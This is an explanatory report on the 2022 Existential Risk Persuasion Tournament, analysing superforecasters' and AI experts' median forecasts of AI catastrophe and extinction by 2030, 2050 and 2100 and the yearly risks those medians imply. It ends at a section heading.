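# Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

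## How the 2022 tournament worked

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 people estimated the chance that artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats would kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions and put them to use, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half the entrants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and the others were experts on the threats. The two groups' forecasts about AI were far apart at the start and remained so at the end.

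In an ordinary forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on clearly defined events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. This does not work for human extinction by 2100, because the outcome may not be known for decades and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction occurred. A few months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on the accuracy of such forecasts comes slowly and that good stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. Much of the XPT's design was meant to address these problems.

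Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania psychologist whose research first identified superforecasters, applied for the grant in the summer of 2021. Karger later explained why in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own estimates for each risk. People quoted the table widely, though it reflected one person's judgement on half a dozen fields. After COVID-19 arrived, various people claimed to have predicted it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what many informed people thought about such risks but found none. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds two aims: to see whether people with opposing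 views could change each other's minds, and to learn whether people who are good at short-term forecasting tend to hold particular views about the long term.

### Who took part

The superforecasters earned the name in tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's earlier research programme, on questions such as the winner of a foreign election or the future price of gold. Most of those questions ran for two years or less. The superforecasters' record is good evidence of skill at short-term forecasting, which differs a great deal from estimating AI risk in 2100, and the institute notes that nobody has tested superforecasters over such a long span.

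The organisers recruited experts by writing to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, biological risk, nuclear risk or climate change, and by asking their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants based on their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. It consists of experts who were willing to spend four months debating catastrophic risks with strangers, and about half of those who began dropped out, so it cannot be taken to represent AI researchers in general.

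The tournament had 169 participants, probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but someone most likely swapped the two labels, because 89 superforecasters filled in the survey before the tournament and 88 answered the question on AI catastrophe.

The 80 or so experts covered several fields, so few knew about any one risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023), which uses the tournament's pandemic forecasts, counts only 14 biosecurity experts, and Karger recalls about ten on nuclear risk. The AI group was larger because the organisers recruited experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each topic and had written many about AI. Twenty-three AI experts answered a survey after the tournament, so the group had at least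 that many members. The institute's "domain expert" figure for AI risk therefore reflects the views of a few dozen people at most. The superforecaster figure is based on more people.

The institute also put similar questions to members of the public in a separate survey. They did not join the teams or the debate.

### From private forecasts to final updates

Everyone had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each entrant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost, and could choose to answer more. Clancy counts 59 questions in all. The institute later gave a figure of 172, presumably because it counted each date within a question separately.

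The work then went through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. The organisers formed teams of one type, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields. Team members discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
3. Each superforecaster team merged with an expert team. The combined team debated again, and its members could revise again.
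4. Teams read the forecasts and arguments of other teams, and everyone made a last update.

The first stage recorded what participants thought before they had any contact with each other, so the organisers could compare it with the last stage and measure the effect of four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, found that neither side had materially changed the other's views. No such comparison exists for the shorter-range questions because too few people answered them early on, which Karger considers a flaw in the design.

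At every stage, entrants explained their forecasts in writing, and each team summarized its members' arguments, including those of dissenters. Karger puts the total written at more than five million words. Clancy says most people spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They worked largely in comment threads, with teammates they knew only by username. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2023 notice accompanying the results, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the reasoning had faded from memory. Another had wanted to set up calls instead. Comment threads were a slow way to debate such a complicated subject, but earlier surveys of experts on these risks had involved no debate at all.

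Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so none of them reflect that release or anything after it. The institute has not had the same people update their answers since.

### The two AI questions

The organisers spent about six months on definitions before the tournament. Karger had found that earlier writers used "AI risk" to mean anything from public annoyance to human extinction, so their estimates could not be compared. The organisers gave every forecaster the same pages of definitions.

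For **AI catastrophe**, entrants gave the probability that AI would cause the deaths, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the humans alive at the start of that period. For **AI extinction**, they gave the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". They answered each question for the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100.

About eight billion people were alive in 2022, so the catastrophe threshold was some 800 million deaths, about ten times the toll of the Second World War. The extinction threshold was much higher, since a few surviving villages in remote places would be enough to make the answer "no". Almost any route to extinction would involve a catastrophe first, so a consistent forecaster would give extinction the lower probability. Neither question covered a future in which AI systems take permanent control but leave most people alive.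 Many writers on AI would call that an existential disaster, and a forecaster who thought it likely could still have given low probabilities for both questions.

Each answer is a cumulative probability, meaning the chance that the event has happened at any time up to the given date. Someone who gives 1% by 2030 and 4% by 2050 therefore thinks there is a 3% chance that the event first happens between those dates. A cumulative probability can't fall as the date gets later, but at least one participant remembered seeing entries that were higher for 2030 than for 2050.

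The format of the answer may also matter. In its survey of the public, the institute asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The median was about a million times lower among those asked for odds. The two versions also gave different examples of everyday and rare events, so the format may not explain the whole difference. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format would affect tournament entrants less, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but nobody ran the same test on the entrants, and even an effect a thousand times weaker would be large.

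### Why the published figures are medians

The institute reports each group's median, or middle answer. A mean would have been nearly useless here, because one extreme answer could dominate it. For AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million, their lowest answer was zero and their highest first-stage answer was 21.9%. Among 88 answers, that highest one would raise the mean by about 0.25 percentage points, roughly 2,500 times the median. (This calculation uses the published numbers but is not the institute's own.) When a reader of the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* asked about the large standard deviation for this question, a staff member replied that the answers were so far from a bell curve that the figure was "a little misleading".

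The median hides the minority of forecasters who gave high probabilities, whose views are relevant to a debate about extinction. The confidence intervals around the median show how much it might change with a different sample of forecasters, not how unsure each forecaster was. The person with the median forecast for 2030 may not be the person with the median forecast for 2050, so a line through the medians for the three dates may not match any participant's forecasts.

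### How the organisers rewarded accuracy

For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set money aside to pay bonuses once the outcomes were known. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best by stating what they really believe. The best-known example penalises a forecaster by the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is *q* and states *p* expects a penalty of

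*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. With a true belief of 10%, stating 10% gives an expected penalty of 0.09, while stating 30% gives 0.13.

The bonus gave forecasters no reason to be honest about the risk of extinction, even by a date as near as 2030. They could collect it only if people were still around, and in that case the best forecast would have been zero. Still, few entrants are likely to have lowered their forecasts for a small payment.

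For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. On each long-range question about existential risk, entrants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would say.

Suppose Ana thinks the chance of some disaster by 2100 is 20%, and predicts that the superforecasters' median will be 3% and the experts' 10%. Ben thinks the chance is 0.1%, and predicts medians of 2.5% and 5%. The medians turn out to be 2% and 6%. If the score is the total distance from the two medians, Ana misses by 1 + 4 = 5 percentage points and Ben by 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so Ben wins. Their own estimates of the chance of disaster don't affect the score, so Ana would lose even if hers were right.

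The method assumes that the people whose answers entrants have to predict are careful and well informed. If they are, the surest way to predict their answers is to study the question as they would, so rewarding accurate predictions also rewards thinking hard about the truth. But if those people share a mistake, the method rewards entrants for predicting it. Karger gives the example of a random passer-by in New York. Asked to predict what such a person would say about a complicated subject, a sensible forecaster might just answer 50%.

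Some experimental evidence supports this method. Karger described a study in which he and his colleagues split 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and asked them short-range questions with checkable answers. One group had no incentive, one earned money for being close to the truth, and one earned money for being close to superforecasters' forecasts. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one. Because the study could only use questions that resolve soon, it does not show whether the result carries over to a date such as 2100, for which superforecasters have no record.

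The institute's posts describe the long-range forecasts as "incentivised" through reciprocal scoring, but Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris that participants were paid for their predictions of other people's answers. The institute mainly reports the personal forecasts, which carried no such reward. These include the well-known medians for AI catastrophe and extinction by 2050 and 2100, though participants formed their views over months of argument while earning money for other parts of their work.

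## What each group forecast for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For AI extinction by the same date, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians for all three dates:

| Outcome | Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
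|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI domain experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI domain experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The expert rows cover only the AI specialists, not the tournament's experts on nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate. The figures in the table range from one in a million to about one in eight.

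### Two ways to measure the gap

The experts' median is higher in every case. Whether the gap grows or shrinks over time depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. The ratios and differences below were calculated for this report from the published medians, not by the institute.

| Outcome | Measure of the gap | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' | 35 | 7 | 6 |
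| AI catastrophe | Difference in percentage points | 0.34 | 4.27 | 9.87 |
| AI extinction | Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |
| AI extinction | Difference in percentage points | 0.02 | 1.07 | 2.62 |

The superforecasters' median forecast for AI catastrophe is 213 times higher for 2100 than for 2030, while the experts' is 34 times higher. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' therefore falls to about a sixth of its 2030 value. The difference in percentage points still grows, because the experts started from a far higher figure and their smaller proportional rise added more points.

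The ratio is the better guide to how much evidence it would take to bring the groups together. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other. Moving from the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 to the experts' would take evidence about 200 times more likely if extinction were coming than if it were not. For 2100, the factor is about eight.

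For decisions about how much to spend on prevention, the difference between the groups' forecasts matters more than the ratio. The forecasts for 2030 differ 35-fold, but with a threshold of 800 million deaths, the gap of 0.34 percentage points amounts to at least 2.7 million expected deaths. The forecasts for 2100 differ only sixfold, but the gap of 9.87 points amounts to at least 79 million. This rough calculation uses the medians and ignores population growth.

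The two groups agreed more on priorities than on probabilities. Surveys before and after the tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception among the spending questions was how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. After the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second on that question.

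### Extinction as a share of catastrophe

The groups are further apart on extinction than on catastrophe at every date. The same pattern appears when the risks are combined. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that experts of all kinds gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and superforecasters 9%, while for extinction from any cause the medians were 6% and 1%. (Later in the interview he gives 6% and 1% as the figures for AI extinction, apparently by a slip.)

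Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how likely that group thought it was that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI domain experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

The experts' probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', and their probability that such a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone was nearly six times as high. Multiplied together, these differences account for the 200-fold gap between the two groups' forecasts of extinction. For 2100, the groups were close on how likely a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone, so almost all of the remaining gap on extinction comes from their disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

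The convergence is stronger for the risk each group added after 2050. Between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' median rises by 1.4 percentage points for catastrophe and 0.35 points for extinction, so extinction is 25% of the added catastrophe risk. The experts' medians rise by 7 and 1.9 points, which makes extinction 27%. The typical superforecaster and the typical AI expert may therefore have agreed about how likely an AI catastrophe late in the century would be to cause extinction, and disagreed mainly about how likely such a catastrophe was.

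These shares are approximate, since the two medians may come from different people. A catastrophe in 2028 that led to extinction in 2033 would count towards the 2030 figure for catastrophe but not the one for extinction, which lowers the share for the early dates.

Some forecasters may also have had a milder event in mind than the extinction question described. With eight billion people alive, falling below 5,000 means losing 99.99994% of them. A reader commenting on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suspected that many participants had really estimated the chance of losing 99% or 99.99% of the population, which would leave 80 million or 800,000 survivors. He proposed asking about several thresholds between 10% and near-total loss. The tournament had none, so we can't tell whether he was right, but if he was, the extinction figures are too high.

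Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by each date. Their median forecasts were 0.5% for nuclear weapons and 0.01% for AI by 2030, and 4% and 2.13% by 2100. They also thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause extinction by 2030, but not by 2050 or 2100. Their median for extinction by 2100 was about five times as high for AI (0.38%) as for nuclear weapons (0.074%).

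### The range of answers behind the medians

Individual forecasters differed far more than the two medians do. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, pooled 163 answers on AI extinction by 2100, from superforecasters and from experts in every field, and expressed them as yearly rates. Turning those rates back into a total chance over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 gives the following picture, leaving out answers of exactly zero:

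| Position among the answers | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Lowest above zero | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | 0.0001% |
| Median | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 37% |
| Highest | 92% |

The 95th-percentile answer is about 400,000 times the 5th-percentile answer, while the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for the same question differ by a factor of eight. People who had read the same background material and argued for four months gave answers ranging from almost impossible to almost certain.

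The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. In the tournament's published data, nearly all their answers for extinction by 2100 lie between about 0.1% and near certainty, with two far lower. Their answers for 2030 spread over roughly ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The superforecasters' answers on AI were also more scattered by this measure for 2030 than for 2100. In percentage points, however, the forecasts for 2030 were closer together, since almost everyone gave a small number.

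Seven of the 163 participants gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero, and six of those were superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds and any multiple of zero is zero. Grilo calls such answers unreasonable but supposes the forecasters meant "astronomically low". Some may have rounded down. The zeros hardly affect the median, because answers of one in a billion would also fall below it.

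The highest first-stage answer from a superforecaster for 2030 was 21.9%, about 1,100 times the AI experts' median. The institute's chart of the answers does not show it because the axis stops a little above the 95th percentile.

With answers this scattered, the choice of average makes a large difference. The median of the pooled forecasts for 2100 is about 1%. Compounding the mean of Grilo's yearly rates over the 78 years gives about 9%. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude and so gives a tiny answer as much pull as a large one, comes to about 0.4%. (The conversions to 2100 are not Grilo's, and the plain mean of the original answers would be somewhat below 9%.)

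A serious argument for the mean is that anyone who thinks each participant equally likely to be right, and has no other information, should adopt it as their own probability. A one-in-ten chance that the risk is 50% already makes the overall risk at least 5%. The argument against it is that participants are not equally likely to be right, and some of the highest answers may be careless or overconfident. The median limits the influence of those answers, but it would be the same whether the most worried tenth of forecasters had said 20% or 90%.

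### The forecasters who best predicted others

One way to decide whose answers deserve more weight is to look at reciprocal scores, which measured how well participants predicted other people's forecasts. Hadshar gives separate medians for the top fifth of each group:

| Outcome | Top fifth of | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 16 | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
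| AI catastrophe | AI domain experts | 5 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 16 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI extinction | AI domain experts | 5 | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

High-scoring experts' median forecast for catastrophe by 2100 was a quarter of the median for all experts, and their median for extinction by 2100 was about a twelfth. High-scoring superforecasters also tended to give lower figures than other superforecasters, though the difference was slight for catastrophe by 2100. The two high-scoring groups gave nearly the same forecasts for catastrophe by 2050, at 0.46% and 0.5%.

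These lower figures should count for more if people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts are also good at predicting events. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for questions about 2100. The tournament's results give reasons for doubt. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting what superforecasters would say, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have already known their colleagues' opinions.

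The comparison within the expert group has a related problem, because people often assume that others think much as they do. An expert who privately put the risk at 0.3% would then guess a low number for the superforecasters and be nearly right, while one who put it at 30% would guess too high. In line with this, Karger and colleagues found that participants who were strongly concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. That could be a sign of generally poor judgement, which would be a reason to trust their own forecasts less. It could also be an ordinary mistake for someone with a minority view, which would have no bearing on whether the view is correct.

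The expert figures also come from five people, so each median is the middle person's answer. Replacing one expert in the top fifth could have made it several times higher or lower.

### How much a median of one in a million can convey

The institute's survey of the public gives reason to be careful with the smallest numbers. The institute first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and the median answers for 2100 were 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Those are close to the AI experts' figures and well above the superforecasters'. A follow-up survey drew on the same sample but asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". It also showed them ten events of known probability, including:

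- a coin landing on tails, at 1 in 2
- dying from lightning over a lifetime, at 1 in 300,000
- a random newborn becoming US president, at 1 in 10 million

The public clearly had no stable estimate of extinction risk in mind. In the second set of answers, the median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than in the first, and the median for AI extinction fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

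Either the odds format or the examples could have produced the drop. People who answer in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. Respondents may also have used the list of rare events as a scale. Someone who thought extinction was less likely than anything on the list would then write a number above 10 million, as the median respondent did. An experiment could separate the two causes by showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group only common events as odds.

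Even if the format affected tournament entrants less than the public, practice on ordinary forecasting questions does little to teach anyone the difference between one in a million and one in 10,000. Suppose a forecaster gives one in a million to many unrelated events. An observer would have to see about 30,000 of them fail to happen, without exception, to rule out a true probability of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. No superforecaster has a record that long. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

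The direction of the error is hard to guess. Morris cites research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which found that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to consider them. Entrants in the tournament were asked to consider the probability of extinction for four months, which would push their forecasts up. Those who gave zeros may show the opposite tendency.

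The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 from natural causes other than disease, such as an asteroid impact, was 0.0004%, or four in a million. Their figure for AI extinction by 2030 was similar but somewhat lower, at one in a million. By 2050 their AI figure was about 20 times the natural one, and by 2100 almost 90 times. This pattern fits a belief that dangerous AI was practically impossible within eight years but a real possibility within eighty. It supports reading "one in a million" as "negligible", but doesn't show that it was a better answer than one in 100,000 or one in ten million.

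The same uncertainty affects the ratios between the groups. If the percentage format raised everyone's answers by the same factor, the experts' forecast of extinction by 2100 would still be eight times the superforecasters', although the gap in percentage points would shrink. But the format may not have affected both groups equally. If it raised the experts' answers by a factor ten times larger, correcting both forecasts would move the experts from 3% to slightly below the superforecasters, who originally gave 0.38%, and the disagreement about 2100 would disappear. There is no particular reason to think this happened. According to Morris, in September 2023 the institute planned to test forecasters on simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known, and to ask them whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

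## The yearly risk these figures imply

The medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are cumulative, and the periods ending on those dates last about eight, 20 and 50 years. Converting the medians into a yearly risk makes the periods comparable and indicates when forecasters thought the danger would be greatest. For both groups, the implied risk of an AI catastrophe in an average year is many times higher between 2031 and 2050 than before 2031. It falls after 2050, but the evidence for that fall is weak.

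Unless a source is named, the yearly figures below are calculations from the published medians. Nobody in the tournament gave them as forecasts.

### From cumulative probability to yearly risk

Yearly risk, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026), a guide for medical researchers, describes it as the rate of events among those still at risk. Just as the rate in a drug trial excludes patients who have already died, the yearly risk of a catastrophe excludes futures in which it has already happened.

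Suppose the cumulative probability is *P*₁ at the start of a period and *P*₂ at the end, *n* years later. The chance of reaching the start without the event is 1 − *P*₁, and the chance of reaching the end without it is 1 − *P*₂. Dividing the later figure by the earlier one gives the chance of getting through the period safely, for a world that has reached its start. With a steady yearly risk *h*, that chance is e^(−*hn*), so

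*h* = −ln[(1 − *P*₂) / (1 − *P*₁)] / *n*

Take the AI experts' medians for catastrophe, which were 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050:

1. The chance of no catastrophe is 0.9965 by the end of 2030 and 0.95 by the end of 2050.
2. Dividing 0.95 by 0.9965 gives 0.9533, the chance of getting through 2031 to 2050 without one.
3. Minus the natural logarithm of 0.9533 is 0.0478.
4. Dividing by 20 years gives 0.0024, or 0.24% a year.

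Dividing the added 4.65 percentage points by 20 gives nearly the same figure, 0.23% a year. This shortcut becomes less accurate as the cumulative probability grows, because it doesn't exclude futures in which a catastrophe has already happened.

The result is an average over the period. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of how technological progress affects humanity's chance of survival, uses a version of the formula in which the risk can change from moment to moment. In that version, the chance of survival is e raised to the power of minus the area under the curve of yearly risk. Two cumulative forecasts therefore determine the area under the curve between their dates, but not how the risk changes between them.

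Clancy had already made this kind of conversion for the tournament's pandemic forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. His formula compounds annually instead of continuously, which makes almost no difference at such low probabilities. He also counted seven years from 2023 to 2030, whereas the first period here runs eight years and two months, from the close of forecasting to the end of 2030. Using seven years would raise the figures for that period by a sixth.

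### The four series

| Outcome | Group | November 2022 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI catastrophe | AI domain experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| AI extinction | AI domain experts | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

The highest yearly risk in the table is the experts' 0.24% for catastrophe between 2031 and 2050, or about 1 in 420. The lowest is the superforecasters' figure for extinction before 2031, about 1 in 8 million.

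The yearly risk rises steeply after 2030 in all four series. The superforecasters' figure for catastrophe rises about 30-fold and their figure for extinction about 120-fold, while the experts' figures rise about sixfold and 22-fold. After 2050, three of the series fall by 21% to 36%, but the superforecasters' figure for extinction rises to nearly five times its level in the previous two decades.

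After 2050, the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk about 5.5 times the superforecasters' for both catastrophe and extinction. For extinction, this gap is smaller than the eightfold gap in the cumulative figures for 2100, which include the earlier decades.

The table divides each group's total for 2100 among the three periods. For comparison, the last row gives each period's share of the years to 2100.

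| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 34% | 66% |
| AI catastrophe | AI domain experts | 3% | 39% | 58% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.03% | 8% | 92% |
| AI extinction | AI domain experts | 0.7% | 36% | 63% |
| Share of the time | | 10% | 26% | 64% |

Over a third of the extinction risk that the experts forecast for the century falls before 2051, compared with 8% for the superforecasters. On the superforecasters' medians, almost all of the risk lies in a period that was still 28 years away when they made their forecasts. This difference in timing matters for deciding how soon to act, as does the difference in the totals.

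### Comparison with a constant yearly risk

People often turn a forecast for 2100 into a yearly figure by spreading it evenly over the century, as Grilo did with the individual forecasts of AI extinction. This is a reasonable way to change units, but it doesn't show how the risk is distributed over time. The next table shows what each group would have forecast for 2030 and 2050 if it had expected a constant yearly risk and kept the same median for 2100.

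| Outcome | Group | Constant yearly risk | By 2030: constant risk | By 2030: actual median | By 2050: constant risk | By 2050: actual median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.028% | 0.22% | 0.01% | 0.77% | 0.73% |
| AI catastrophe | AI domain experts | 0.16% | 1.3% | 0.35% | 4.5% | 5% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0049% | 0.04% | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
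| AI extinction | AI domain experts | 0.039% | 0.32% | 0.02% | 1.09% | 1.1% |

A constant yearly risk at the century's average comes very close to the superforecasters' 2050 figure for catastrophe and the experts' 2050 figure for extinction. This is because the yearly risk implied by these forecasts is well below that average before 2031 and above it for the next 20 years, and the differences cancel out by the end of 2050.

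A constant yearly risk derived from the 2100 medians greatly overstates the risk these forecasters expected by 2030. It is about four times too high for the experts' forecast of catastrophe and 16 times too high for their forecast of extinction. For the superforecasters, it is 22 times too high for catastrophe and 400 times too high for extinction.

### How firm the fall after 2050 is

The tournament's forecasts of natural disasters provide a check on the method. The yearly chance of a large asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption should barely change within a century, so the yearly risk implied by these forecasts should be nearly constant. For extinction from natural causes other than disease, Hadshar reports superforecaster medians that imply a nearly constant risk, as expected, of 0.00005% a year in the first two periods and 0.00006% in the third. The level, about 1 in 2 million a year,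 is also plausible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research on the geological record and the survival of other mammals that puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year.

For natural catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people, the same method gives 0.0003%, 0.0006% and 0.0007% a year for the three periods. The risk appears to double after 2030, though there is no physical reason for it to. A twofold change between periods can therefore come from the way people answer, and the falls of 21% to 36% in the AI series are smaller than that. The rises in the AI series after 2030 are far larger and much harder to dismiss.

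Yearly risk also falls after 2050 in forecasts unrelated to AI. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear catastrophe imply a risk of about 0.06% a year before 2031, 0.07% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.04% afterwards. Clancy found the same pattern for pandemics that kill more than 1% of people. In biosecurity experts' forecasts, the yearly risk from natural pathogens rises from 0.14% to 0.21% and then falls to 0.07%. He calls these results weak evidence because most of the changes were much smaller than the uncertainty in the medians. Forecasters may have expected the world to get better at handling every kind of disaster. They may also not have raised their answers for 2100 enough to account for the last period being two and a half times as long as the one before it.

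Among the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the yearly risk mostly doesn't fall. In the top fifth of superforecasters, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises from 0.023% in 2031–2050 to 0.028% after 2050. In the top fifth of experts, it roughly doubles, from 0.024% to 0.051%. The yearly risk of extinction also rises for these superforecasters, but it falls slightly for the experts, from 0.0040% to 0.0032%. These groups are too small to be good evidence that the risk really rises, but they show that the fall depends on which participants are in the sample.

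#### Medians can create a peak that nobody forecast

The three medians for a series may come from three different people, and this alone can produce a rise and fall. Imagine a group of three forecasters:

- The first expects a steady risk of 0.1% a year for the whole century.
- The second expects no risk until the end of 2030 and a steady 0.14% a year afterwards.
- The third expects no risk at all.

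With a first period of eight years, their cumulative forecasts are as follows:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Second | 0% | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| Third | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 0% | 2.8% | 7.5% |

The medians imply a yearly risk of zero before 2031, 0.14% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.10% after that. The apparent 29% drop after 2050 is the same size as the one in the experts' extinction series, but none of the three forecasters expected the risk to fall.

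The remedy is to work out each person's yearly risks before summarising them. The individual forecasts needed for this are public in the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a package of code and data for reproducing the tournament's results, which identifies people by user number instead of name. Grilo's analysis treats each person separately, but it uses only the answers for 2100 and assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't show how many people expected the risk to fall.

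Clancy's work on pandemics suggests that the pattern of yearly risk over time could vary considerably from person to person. He made a pessimistic set of forecasts, close to the 90th percentile of the experts' answers at each date. Adjusted for the chance that some other upheaval comes first, the yearly risk in this set began at about 0.75%, fell to 0.34% after 2030 and rose to 0.64% after 2050. The experts' median forecasts implied a yearly risk that rose and then fell.

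#### Three dates cannot locate a peak

Even one person's three forecasts would not establish when the yearly risk is greatest. For example, the experts' medians for catastrophe are consistent with a yearly risk that stays at its early average of 0.043% until some year after 2030, then jumps to a higher level that lasts through 2050. That level is 0.24% if the jump comes at the start of 2031, 0.43% if it comes at the start of 2041, and 0.83% if it comes at the start of 2046. In all three cases, the cumulative risk reaches 5% by 2050.

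The peak could also fall after 2050. The experts' medians are consistent with a yearly risk of 0.77% throughout the 2050s, three times the average for 2031 to 2050, and no risk for the next four decades. The table of yearly risks would not show such a peak, because it spreads the same total evenly over 50 years.

Clancy faced this problem when he tried to estimate how much the danger from engineered pandemics would grow once the technology to make them became widespread. The three forecasts did not show when that would happen, so he had to assume a date. He chose 2038 for the superforecasters, partly because any year from 2030 to 2041 gave a similar result. Later years implied a much larger increase.

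### What could produce a later fall

If many forecasters did expect a lower yearly risk after 2050, they may have seen the arrival of advanced AI as a one-time danger, or expected protective measures to improve. Because forecasters are unsure how dangerous AI is, the average yearly risk can also fall even if the danger doesn't diminish in any possible future, since reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would be evidence that AI is less dangerous.

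#### A one-time danger

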